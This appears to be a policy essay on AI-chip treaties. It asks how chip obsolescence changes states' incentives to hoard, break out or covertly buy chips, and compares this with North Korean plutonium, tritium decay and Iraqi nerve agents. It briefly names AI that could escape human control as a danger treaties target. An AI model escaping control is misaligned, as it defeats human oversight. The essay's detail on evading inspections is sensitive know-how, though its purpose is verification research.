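# Hidden AI Chips and Hidden Weapons: How Obsolescence Changes the Incentive to Cheat on a Treaty

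## How the lifetime of a stockpile affects the incentive to cheat

Researchers have drafted several treaties under which states would limit or halt the development of advanced AI, and most depend on counting AI chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for training and running AI models. To add up different chips, analysts convert each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, or H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and an H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion of them per second. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

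Counting AI chips resembles the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium, but chips become outdated much faster. Plutonium, enriched uranium and missiles stay useful for decades, while newer chips outclass an AI chip within a few hardware generations. A secret stockpile of chips might therefore be a poor investment for a government that intends to cheat. Or the short life of chips might only change how that government cheats, leading it to break the treaty quickly using chips it holds openly, or to make small, steady illegal purchases.

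### Why the treaties count chips

Developers train the largest models for weeks or months on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data. An H100 passes data to its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a top gaming card, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Training on gaming cards is possible but slow and expensive, so the specialized chips end up in the data centers of large organizations, where inspectors can find them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that algorithms and data also matter to AI progress but are harder to track.

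Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one dominant manufacturer (TSMC), three suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML). Inspectors posted at those firms could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to its data center. A treaty might count even small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about two servers' worth.

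Under such a treaty, each state would first give inspectors a baseline declaration of everything it holds. A state could hide chips by leaving some out of that declaration, or by acquiring more later and not reporting them. It is uncertain how many chips a state could hide in these ways. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers located only 15 percent of the total.

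### Three ways to cheat

A state can hoard chips by buying them before the treaty takes effect, leaving them off its baseline declaration and keeping them for later use. It needs money up front, a false declaration that survives scrutiny, and secrecy for as long as the stockpile exists. The danger is greatest at the beginning. If inspectors control the supply of new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only when a state joins, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expects the parties to locate and track such a large share of existing chips that few would remain to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure, and cannot rule out that a state that works at concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

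A state can break out without hidden chips by declaring its data centers, admitting inspectors, and later using the declared machines for a forbidden training run. This works only if its breakout time, from the decision to break out until it has the prohibited capability, is shorter than the time other states take to notice and respond. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore call for warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, part of the mathematical literature on inspections, calls this deadline the "critical time", defined as the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose.

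The remaining route is to make repeated secret purchases over years. This requires less foresight than hoarding, and it allows the buyer to replace old chips with current ones. But it also requires suppliers who will break the rules and enough luck to avoid detection in every transaction. States and firms do attempt it. By Epoch AI's count, alleged diversions of chips under existing export controls reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

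*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into checking completeness and checking correctness. Completeness means that the count includes every chip that could train a model, and both hoarding and covert procurement defeat it. Correctness means that the owners use the counted chips as declared. A state that breaks out can pass every completeness test until it starts.

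### What age takes away

Writers on AI chips often say that a stockpile "loses value" without specifying which value. The simplest loss is attrition, in which the stock physically fails or decays, as when a chip burns out or a chemical agent breaks down in its container.

A stockpile becomes obsolete as it loses relative value, which is what it can do compared with what rivals have at the same time. If a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents while its rival owns a million, and the rival's holdings then grow tenfold, the hidden stockpile falls from a tenth of the rival's computing power to a hundredth, even though every chip still works.

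The absolute value of a stockpile is what it can do regardless of what anyone else has. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s running constantly could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid runs above that size. The same chips could do the same work in any later two years, provided they still functioned, no matter what a rival bought in the meantime.

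Attrition lowers a hoard's absolute value, but algorithmic progress can raise it, because better methods reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose a fifth of the hoard's chips fail over some years, while better methods halve the computing that a given model requires. The surviving chips can then support 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as many of those models as the full hoard could at the start. If the rival's computing has grown tenfold in that time, the hoard is far behind in relative terms, even though it is more capable than when its owner hid it.

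### Two aims a treaty can have

How much less worrying obsolescence makes a hidden stockpile depends on the treaty's purpose. Baker reviews nuclear agreements with two different aims. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the number or types of ready-to-use weapons on each side to keep the two rivals roughly equal. A few extra warheads in a force of thousands would hardly have upset that balance. The nonproliferation treaties commit all but ten states to having no nuclear weapons. For a country bound by them, the first bomb is the violation that matters, and it is just as destructive whatever weapons the great powers own.

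An AI treaty could aim to keep rivals level or to keep everyone from building a dangerous model, such as one that can design weapons or escape human control. Under the first aim, a cheater gains only by pulling ahead, so the relative value of the hidden chips matters. Under the second, their absolute value matters, because old chips that can train a dangerous model defeat the treaty even if the rest of the world has better ones.

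*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. In the illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheats throughout and the leader does nothing, it overtakes the leader's frozen position. The leader still restarts on schedule and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the follower can use its temporary lead to lasting effect, but not if its only aim is to build such AI first.

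### The argument in its early form

The idea that old chips matter less goes back at least to Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring training runs. By then, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme required, and governments might never locate some of them. Shavit suggested that the importance of these chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-running trend toward more transistors per chip. But in the same paper, Shavit also wrote that inspectors must know there are "no secret stockpiles of chips".

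The two statements are compatible, since untracked chips from before the scheme might become less important while inspectors track everything made afterwards. But in an appendix to the paper, Shavit expects Moore's Law and algorithmic progress to keep reducing the number of chips required for any specific capability, and proposes enforcing the rules on smaller quantities to compensate. Moore's Law reduces only the number of new chips required, while algorithmic progress reduces the number of old chips required too. A stockpile too small to be dangerous one year could therefore become dangerous later, even if no chips are added to it.

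Baker's study appeared the same year and compares nuclear and AI verification. An appendix lists four major differences: states had already seen the danger of nuclear weapons when they negotiated; enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can sample, and AI has no obvious counterpart; AI inspectors may have to judge how someone has used software and hardware; and the supply chain for chips is far more concentrated than that for uranium. Baker does not list durability among these differences, the similarities, or the factors left undecided. The omission makes sense because Baker was asking whether inspectors could verify an agreement. Inspectors have to count short-lived items as carefully as durable ones, but an item's lifetime affects whether a state would want to hide it.

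Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile". Belfield proposes an agreement under which states that reject international safeguards would lose access to advanced chips. Since earlier generations go out of date in years or even months, a company that loses access to new chips soon cannot compete at the frontier. This reasoning is sound for competition at the frontier, which depends on the relative value of a company's chips. It is much less reassuring about a state that only wants to reach a fixed level of capability.

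In a recent version of this argument, Parshall reasons that computing done in secret loses value because a later training run with better equipment and methods will surpass an earlier one. The pace depends on growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, in the efficiency of algorithms and in spending. He therefore wants inspectors to discover a covert training network within about two years. This version has the same limit as the earlier one, because a dangerous model that a state finished in secret does not become harmless when someone else trains a better one.

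### When cheating pays

The branch of game theory that studies inspections gives a simple rule for the cheater's choice. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets the payoff of a state that complies at zero. A state that cheats undetected gains *d*, and a state that inspectors catch loses *b*. If the chance of being caught is *P*, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − *P*) × *d* − *P* × *b*.

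Cheating has a positive expected value whenever *P*, the chance of being caught, is below *d* / (*d* + *b*), where *d* is the gain and *b* is the penalty. If the gain and penalty are equal, inspectors need a better than 50 percent chance of catching the cheater. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need a better than 90 percent chance. At exactly 90 percent, a 10 percent chance of gaining nine units balances a 90 percent chance of losing one.

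Obsolescence enters the rule through the gain. If a hoard's usefulness halves before its owner can put it to work, the detection chance needed for deterrence falls, though by very different amounts:

| Gain compared with penalty | Detection chance needed | Chance needed after the gain halves |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the penalty | 90% | 82% |
| Equal to the penalty | 50% | 33% |
| One ninth of the penalty | 10% | 5% |

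If the gain from cheating halves, a government that was wavering may well drop the plan. A government that expects an overwhelming gain is barely affected, because inspectors would still have to catch it more than 80% of the time to deter it. The gain halves only if the government cares about the stockpile's relative value.

The lifetime of chips also affects *P*, because a cheater who has to keep replacing a stock risks exposure each time. Suppose every covert purchase carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others. The cumulative chance passes 50 percent at the fourteenth purchase and 90 percent at the forty-fifth. A hoarder takes the main risk once, at the declaration, and afterwards has to worry about whistleblowers and chance intelligence discoveries. A short chip life therefore makes a hoard less valuable and repeated purchasing more dangerous. It also gives a hoarder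 reason to use the chips early, because their first months of use are worth more than later ones. In another of his models, Avenhaus assumes that the violator's gain grows in proportion to the time before detection, which fits a stock that holds its value better than it fits aging chips.

The simple rule leaves out mistakes by the inspectors. Avenhaus adds false alarms, which sometimes harm honest states and so make compliance less attractive. Deterring cheating then requires a higher chance of detection. If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 20 percent risk of a false alarm that does half as much harm as the penalty raises the required chance from 50 to 55 percent. Chips with no clear owner could easily lead to false accusations.

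Monitoring can deter cheating even when an attempt would probably succeed. In Gan's example, a state that secretly breaks a pause gains 0.7 units relative to complying if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Under the rule, the required chance of detection is then 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. Monitoring at that level is just enough to remove the incentive, but a state that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the required chance would be higher if the gain from cheating were larger.

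The growth in computing power that makes a hoard obsolete can also help a state that breaks out with its declared chips. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it started two years in. By then, inspectors would have to monitor about twice as intensively to keep the same 32 percent chance of detecting the cheating in time.

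## North Korean plutonium: a stockpile that keeps its value

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, a baseline declaration of its nuclear material. The declaration included about 100 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Within months the inspectors had evidence that North Korea had made more, possibly several kilograms more, but they never found out how much. Plutonium hardly decays, so anything that North Korea left out in 1992 would still work in a weapon today.

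### The declaration and the samples

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992, when it signed the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. That agreement covers all the fissionable material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). By then, a small reactor at Yongbyon had been running for six years. Such reactors create plutonium inside their uranium fuel, and a chemical plant must then process the fuel to extract the plutonium. North Korean officials said that their plant had done this only once, in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. Albright calculates in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that the declared plutonium would have required about 70 of the reactor's nearly 8,000 rods.

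Inspectors took swabs from inside the glove boxes where technicians had handled the purified plutonium. One of its minor isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was purified. The ratio is roughly 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The swabs pointed to separate rounds of extraction in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

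The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed, which implied that the plant had also processed other fuel. The isotopes also showed that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and more heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

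Satellite photographs then showed two apparent waste sites near the plant, which a US official said North Korea had camouflaged shortly before inspections began. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes six months of requests to visit them properly. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the nonproliferation treaty. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

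### How much was missing

The agency told North Korea that the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". If the extra fuel had come from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, there would be at most a few tens of grams of undeclared plutonium, but if it had come from the main reactor, there could be enough for a bomb.

Albright's larger estimate starts from a shutdown of that reactor in 1989. It lasted about 70 days, long enough for operators to have removed between half and all of the reactor's 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the samples suggested 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, so the removed fuel would have held between 7 and 14 kilograms. Because some plutonium always stays in the waste, Albright estimates that North Korea may have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He also warns that such estimates may be too high,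 because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the stockpile.

Inspectors could settle the question by measuring the irradiation of the fuel rods in the reactor. North Korea said most of the rods had been there since 1986. If it had replaced them in 1989, the new ones would show less irradiation. The inspectors asked to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor, much faster than it had said it would, and offered samples only after the rods had gone into a storage pond, where nobody could tell which position each had come from. By June 2 the agency had lost the chance to make the measurement.

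North Korea faced very light penalties for being caught. The agency's board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid. The United States sought UN sanctions but met Chinese and Japanese opposition, and within months it was negotiating to supply two modern power reactors in exchange for a freeze. North Korea could also keep whatever plutonium it had hidden, so it could still benefit from cheating. Avenhaus's rule for when cheating is worthwhile leaves out what happens after detection, which is a reasonable simplification only when detection leads someone to find and remove the stock.

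### Why the question stayed open

Albright estimated that the fuel unloaded in 1994 contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium. The fuel stayed in storage under the freeze for eight years, watched by inspectors, and lost about 6 grams of plutonium to radioactive decay. When the freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and began extracting the plutonium. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

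In 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and in 2007 it agreed to shut and seal Yongbyon and readmit inspectors, as the IAEA records. The talks broke down late in 2008 over how to verify its account of the program, including whether inspectors could take samples, the method that had exposed the discrepancies in 1992. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate the 1992 agreement, told NK News that North Korea probably still resents the agency for catching it. Any new agreement would need a new baseline declaration. Carlson, writing for the analysis site 38 North, argues that an agreement would be unlikely to last unless North Korea were willing to declare all its enrichment and reprocessing plants.

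North Korea has since made far more fissile material than anyone suspected it of hiding in 1992. South Korea's defense ministry estimated in a 2022 white paper that the North had about 70 kilograms of plutonium. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said the North might have as much as 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, well above many independent estimates. The same year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. Production has continued, so the totals are probably higher in 2026. The uranium figure is especially uncertain because enrichment plants are easier to conceal than reactors.

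The disputed 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium would add only one or two weapons to an arsenal of about 50, so they matter much less than they once did. But they can still make as many weapons as before, and they would become decisive again if North Korea ever agreed to disarm completely, because a government that gave up 50 warheads but kept 13 kilograms of old plutonium would still be a nuclear power.

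### How long the materials last

Plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. Between 1992 and 2026, a hidden 13 kilograms would have lost about 13 grams to decay. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, and 25 kilograms of it would have lost less than a milligram over the same period. Iran's enriched uranium is just as durable.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for manufacturing losses, and a skilled designer may need less. Albright assumes about 5 kilograms of plutonium per weapon.

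A finished weapon ages faster than its raw material. As plutonium decays, it displaces atoms in the surrounding metal and leaves tiny bubbles of helium, which might eventually change how the core behaves when explosives compress it. American laboratories studied this partly by mixing in a more radioactive isotope, plutonium-238, so that samples accumulated decades of damage in a few years. In 2006 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the results and concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years. The panel judged that the laboratories had clear ways to compensate for aging in the types with shorter estimates.

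JASON reviewed the subject again in 2019 and was more concerned. It said that the laboratories had given too little priority to research on aging over the previous decade, and it urged the government to resume making cores as quickly as possible, as a hedge. It did not shorten the 100-year figure. The United States also has a stricter standard than a cheating state needs, because it wants confidence in the exact performance of complex warheads without test explosions. The Arms Control Association's *If it Ain't Broke* reports that the US surveillance program examined 11 sample weapons of each of nine types every year. A state that keeps plutonium in a vault could melt it and cast new cores when it wanted them.

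Missiles need more upkeep than plutonium metal, which needs little beyond dry storage and guards. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental missile, in 1970 with an intended service life of ten years. It is still in service more than five decades later, but the Air Force has had to replace many of its internal parts. In two large programs that ran from the 1990s through the 2000s, contractors replaced the guidance system's aging electronics and renewed the solid propellant, which can crack or separate from its casing with age. A government that hid missiles for decades would therefore also need to hide workshops, spare parts and trained crews, and its engineers would want test flights, which other states can see.

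### What durability does to the inspectors' task

Inspectors have to reconstruct the whole history of plutonium production back to the first reactor, because a state can use plutonium it left out of an early declaration at any later date. It can wait until inspectors leave, a treaty collapses or a crisis begins, and lose almost no material in the meantime. If the hidden stock lost its value over time, an unresolved discrepancy from 1992 would matter less each year and eventually stop mattering.

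Honest uncertainty causes trouble too. Albright's estimate for the 1994 core is 25 kilograms, give or take 8, and 8 kilograms is exactly what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Even with no deception at all, outsiders who relied on that calculation could not have ruled out a missing weapon's worth. The error grows with the program. Albright projected that the two smaller reactors North Korea was running or building could together produce about 625 kilograms by 2010. An uncertainty of only 5 percent in that total would be 31 kilograms, or almost four significant quantities. (North Korea never finished the second reactor.)

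Time alone does not reduce these margins, and it can widen them as operators die and records disappear. Access to nuclear sites can still reduce them, because nuclear waste remains measurable for many decades and the graphite in a reactor's core retains traces of how much plutonium the reactor made. The two waste sites could still be informative if North Korea opened them and had not altered them too much.

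The dispute exposed a weakness in the agreements. Baker observes that negotiators had designed the inspection system of that period mainly around declared facilities, and that it repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones elsewhere. States later agreed on a stronger version, the Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors visit suspect sites without first winning a political fight like the one they lost in 1993, but only in states that accept it.

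### Tritium, the material that does not keep

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is an exception among the main materials in nuclear weapons. Its half-life is about 12.3 years, so a stock of *N* grams shrinks after *t* years to

*N* × 2^(−*t*/12.3).

This is a loss of about 5.5 percent a year, and it soon adds up.

| Share remaining | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
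| Uranium-235 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| Plutonium-239 | 99.97% | 99.91% | 99.86% |
| Tritium | 57% | 18% | 6% |

Designers use tritium to get a larger explosion from less plutonium or uranium. When the core begins to explode, the heat fuses tritium with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, which releases a burst of neutrons that speeds up the chain reaction. *Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991) estimates that American warheads that use tritium contain about 4 grams of it on average. As the tritium decays, the yield changes little while the warhead still has more than it needs, then falls steeply until the warhead becomes ineffective. Technicians therefore replaced the small bottles of gas in American warheads every four or five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*.

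A government that wanted 4 grams of tritium in 40 years would have to store 38 grams now. Loy (2024), in *Tritium Matters*, a history of the material, concludes that a state cannot usefully stockpile tritium before a secret weapons program. Tritium would also be no use on its own, because a weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### The proposal to let arsenals decay

In 1981 Alfred Peaslee, an analyst at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that a halt in tritium production would disable half of the tritium-dependent American warheads in about a decade. In September 1988 J. Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, and Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal argued in *Science* that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop making tritium and let its decay set the pace of disarmament. They called the idea the "tritium factor".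 As the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes it, the two countries would retire weapons at roughly the rate tritium decays. Tritium from retired warheads could refill those that remained, so each arsenal would halve in about 12 years.

The timing was good because American tritium production had already stopped. All three working reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, the only source of tritium for US weapons, had closed during 1988, largely over safety. Some members of Congress feared that the halt would become a form of unilateral disarmament. Leventhal's organization, the Nuclear Control Institute, disagreed. In a press release in his archive *Tritium (2)* (1989), eleven scientists denied that there was a shortage and asked the government to prolong the halt.

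The Energy Department had attacked the idea before the article appeared, calling it "a dangerously simplistic idea that threatens US security" in a June 1988 memo that Loy quotes. The department argued that tritium had many legitimate civilian uses, that worldwide regulation would be very complex, and that the IAEA had no responsibility for tritium and would need new techniques to monitor it. It also said that the founders of international nuclear policy had carefully excluded tritium from control. Loy found no evidence for this last claim, but considers most of the practical objections still largely true, although monitoring techniques have since improved.

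Another difficulty was that governments could stretch their supplies. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times that technicians could give each warhead half its usual tritium refill, which would keep yields acceptable for at least two years and double the life of the reserve. Officials said the United States could also obtain tritium from Britain, France or Canada. In early 1989 the Energy Department told the Senate that supplies would last at least until the end of that year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*. Outside experts noted that retiring old weapons faster would free more tritium.

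That is roughly what happened, although the superpowers never agreed to a tritium halt. The end of the Cold War brought large cuts in warheads, and tritium from the retired warheads supplied the remaining ones. Decay alone would have left enough of the 1988 tritium supply for about 11,700 of some 23,000 American warheads by 2000. Cochran and colleagues calculated in 1991 that existing tritium would last until 2000 if the arsenal fell to about 12,000 warheads by that year, or until 2014 if it fell to 4,000 by 2010. *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, described plans to cut the stockpile by about 75 percent from its 1988 level.

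American warheads disappeared at least as fast as the 1988 proposal envisaged, but this is weak evidence that a lack of tritium forced the cuts. Mostly, the cuts seem to have reduced the need for tritium. The Department of Energy explained in 1998 that it had met its needs since 1988 with recycled tritium because arms reductions had shrunk the stockpile. If the government had wanted to keep 23,000 warheads, it would have had a strong reason to restart a reactor or build a new one, and Cochran and colleagues describe plans to do both.

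Recycling could only postpone new production. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson chose to buy tritium as needed from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he reasoned that further arms agreements might make a dedicated military plant unnecessary. In 2003, operators at the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee began placing lithium rods among the reactor fuel, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the rods replace other neutron absorbers, so the station can keep supplying electricity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Civilian Reactor Produces Tritium* describes the first delivery as a departure from the long American practice of keeping civilian and military nuclear work apart. By 2025 the United States was aiming to produce nearly 2 kilograms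 of tritium a year.

Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed adding tritium to a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. SIPRI later published a case for a separate tritium treaty, arguing that governments might accept a gradual decline more readily than immediate disarmament, and VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* (2026) takes up the same plan. But even removing all tritium would not disarm anyone by itself. Kalinowski and Colschen expect it to greatly reduce the yields of American weapons, but a state could still build simpler bombs without tritium. A tritium cutoff would therefore restrain an established nuclear power much more than a country hiding its first few kilograms of plutonium. A country that wanted boosted warheads would have to keep a reactor or a foreign supplier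 working for as long as it wanted them, and inspectors would have a new chance every year to detect this supply.

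## Iraqi nerve agents and Soviet anthrax: weapons that degrade in storage

Half of a supply of tritium decays in about twelve years, but some of Iraq's nerve agent fell below the army's quality standard within months. Instead of hiding a stockpile of weapons that spoil this quickly, a government can keep the factory, or the people and equipment to rebuild one, and make fresh weapons when it wants them. Iraq in the 1990s and the Soviet Union in the 1980s both kept some ability to make weapons they had agreed to give up, but it is harder to show that they did so because the weapons spoiled.

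### Why the sarin spoiled and the mustard lasted

Iraq began producing chemical weapons on a large scale in 1981, during its war with Iran. By 1991 it had made about 3,850 tons of agent and filled some 130,000 munitions, of which it used more than 101,000, according to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). Most of the agent was sulfur mustard, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. Nearly all the rest was nerve agent, which disrupts signals between nerves and can kill in very small doses.

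Two UN bodies inspected Iraq, first UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC. Shortly before the invasion of 2003, UNMOVIC (2003) set out what both had learned about each agent:

| Agent | Declared production | Condition in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur mustard | 2,850 tonnes | Still high purity in shells at least 12 years old |
| Sarin and cyclosarin | 795 tonnes | Under 60% pure on average, below 40% after 3 to 12 months |
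| Tabun | 210 tonnes | Only 30% pure when inspectors had it destroyed |
| VX | 3.9 tonnes | Early batches degraded rapidly |

Impurities were the main problem with the nerve agents. Sarin decomposes by itself, and impurities from poor manufacturing speed this up. Iraq rejected sarin below 40 percent purity, and a typical batch, mediocre to begin with, fell below that within a year. A batch that started at 60 percent and decayed at a steady rate would have lost half its sarin every 5 to 20 months. After twelve years, even the slowest-decaying batch would have been less than 1 percent sarin. Real batches would not have decayed so regularly, but UNMOVIC also thought it unlikely that any sarin left from 1991 was still viable.

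Chemists can add stabilizers to slow the decay. Iraq tried this with VX in 1988, but stabilizers cannot preserve impure VX for long. Nerve agents also decompose faster in hot storage.

Mustard is easier to make well. UNMOVIC attributed the quality of Iraq's mustard to good ingredients, good equipment and years of practice. The mustard still degraded somewhat, and many of the aerial bombs filled with it leaked because the decaying agent raised the pressure inside them. According to an article on openDemocracy, Iraqi mustard also tended to polymerize, which made it less effective.

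### Iraq's choices before the inspectors came

Short shelf life hardly mattered during the war, when Iraq used nerve agent as fast as it could make it. It became a problem after the ceasefire of August 1988, because Iraq wanted chemical weapons as a deterrent, which might have to sit in storage for years.

The fullest account of what Iraq did next comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). After the ceasefire, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, Al Muthanna, stopped making agent and made shampoo, disinfectants and simple pesticides instead. Its chemists kept working on the agent's purity and shelf life. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein boasted in a speech about Iraq's chemical weapons, and within a month the production lines were running again.

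Iraq also adopted crude binary weapons, which keep two ingredients apart until shortly before use. Technicians had to add the second ingredient by hand, but the sarin was then fresh. UNMOVIC says the short life of stored sarin was one reason for the change. By August 1990 Iraq had deployed 1,000 binary bombs and 50 missile warheads, some of them binary.

These two years are the best evidence that perishability encourages standby production. No treaty then barred Iraq from owning chemical weapons (the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited their use), and no inspectors were looking for them, so Iraq did not need to stop production to avoid being caught. But according to the Survey Group, Iraq paused simply because it had no immediate need for more agent. Iraq also did not rely on its factories alone, and later declared that some 28,500 chemical munitions had remained unused in January 1991.

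### What Iraq hid, destroyed and kept

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disarm under inspection before it would lift the embargo on Iraqi oil. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be ineffective and brief, and in early April 1991 they initially decided to hide weapons, chemical ingredients and equipment.

They abandoned that plan within three months. In late June, Iraqi guards blocked a team of nuclear inspectors and fired warning shots, but the team left with photographs and video of undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. The regime feared another war, so it ordered Mahmud Bilal, a senior scientist in the chemical program, to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, officials told him to use the air force and the missile force. Iraq destroyed most of the items in July.

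Much of what Bilal destroyed would have kept far better than finished sarin, including 20 binary missile warheads, hundreds of binary bombs and more than 200 tons of ingredients. Bilal also destroyed 1.5 tons of VX, which had already spoiled. Iraq doesn't seem to have kept a secret reserve of mustard either, although mustard would have stayed potent throughout the years of sanctions. Fear of discovery explains this better than shelf life, which would have led Iraq to give up the sarin and hide the mustard. A single undeclared shell, whatever its condition, could have prolonged the sanctions if inspectors had found it.

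The Survey Group admitted that this account depends heavily on Bilal's word. UN excavations confirmed parts of it, including the remains of the missile warheads, but inspectors could not verify how much VX Iraq had destroyed.

Iraq did keep documents and equipment. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled the country, and Iraq then handed over 12 trunks of chemical weapons papers. Two years later UN inspectors identified 325 pieces of production equipment, 125 analytical instruments and 275 tons of ingredients that Iraq had bought for the old program and kept. Saddam also told the heads of state-owned companies to stop key weapons scientists from leaving the country.

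### How ready Iraq was to start again

In October 2002 the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated that Iraq had resumed producing chemical agents, probably including mustard, sarin and VX. The Iraq Survey Group later found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions after 1991. It concluded that Saddam had never given up his intention to resume making them once sanctions ended and conditions were favorable.

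The group estimated that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard within three to six months. A former nerve agent specialist thought that producing significant quantities of nerve agent would take up to two years and require imported ingredients, which Iraq had apparently not tried to buy in bulk. Iraq was therefore readier to produce mustard, which stores well, than nerve agents, which spoil. A government that had planned its standby capacity around shelf life would have been readier to produce the nerve agents.

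It is also unclear how much of this capacity Iraq had planned. In 1999 Saddam asked how long it would take to build a production line. Officials told him six months for mustard, and he never followed up. From the mid-1990s a government committee had organized research into making about 1,000 chemicals in Iraq, a few of which had been part of the old VX program. The Survey Group could not determine whether the committee meant this work to support weapons. Any country with an oil industry and experienced chemists will have some capacity to make mustard, and in a state-run economy those chemists have few employers other than the government.

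One informant said that Iraq had dismantled its means of mass production but kept the ability to make small batches in secret laboratories, which is exactly what a theory based on perishability predicts. The Iraq Survey Group dismissed this as speculation, because he had repeatedly said that the intelligence service running the laboratories lacked the necessary ingredients. Bilal also thought a secret program unlikely, since 400 to 500 people would have had to know about it. The investigators interviewed nearly 30 of the leading chemical weapons scientists, and none admitted to any such work after 1991 or named anyone who had done it.

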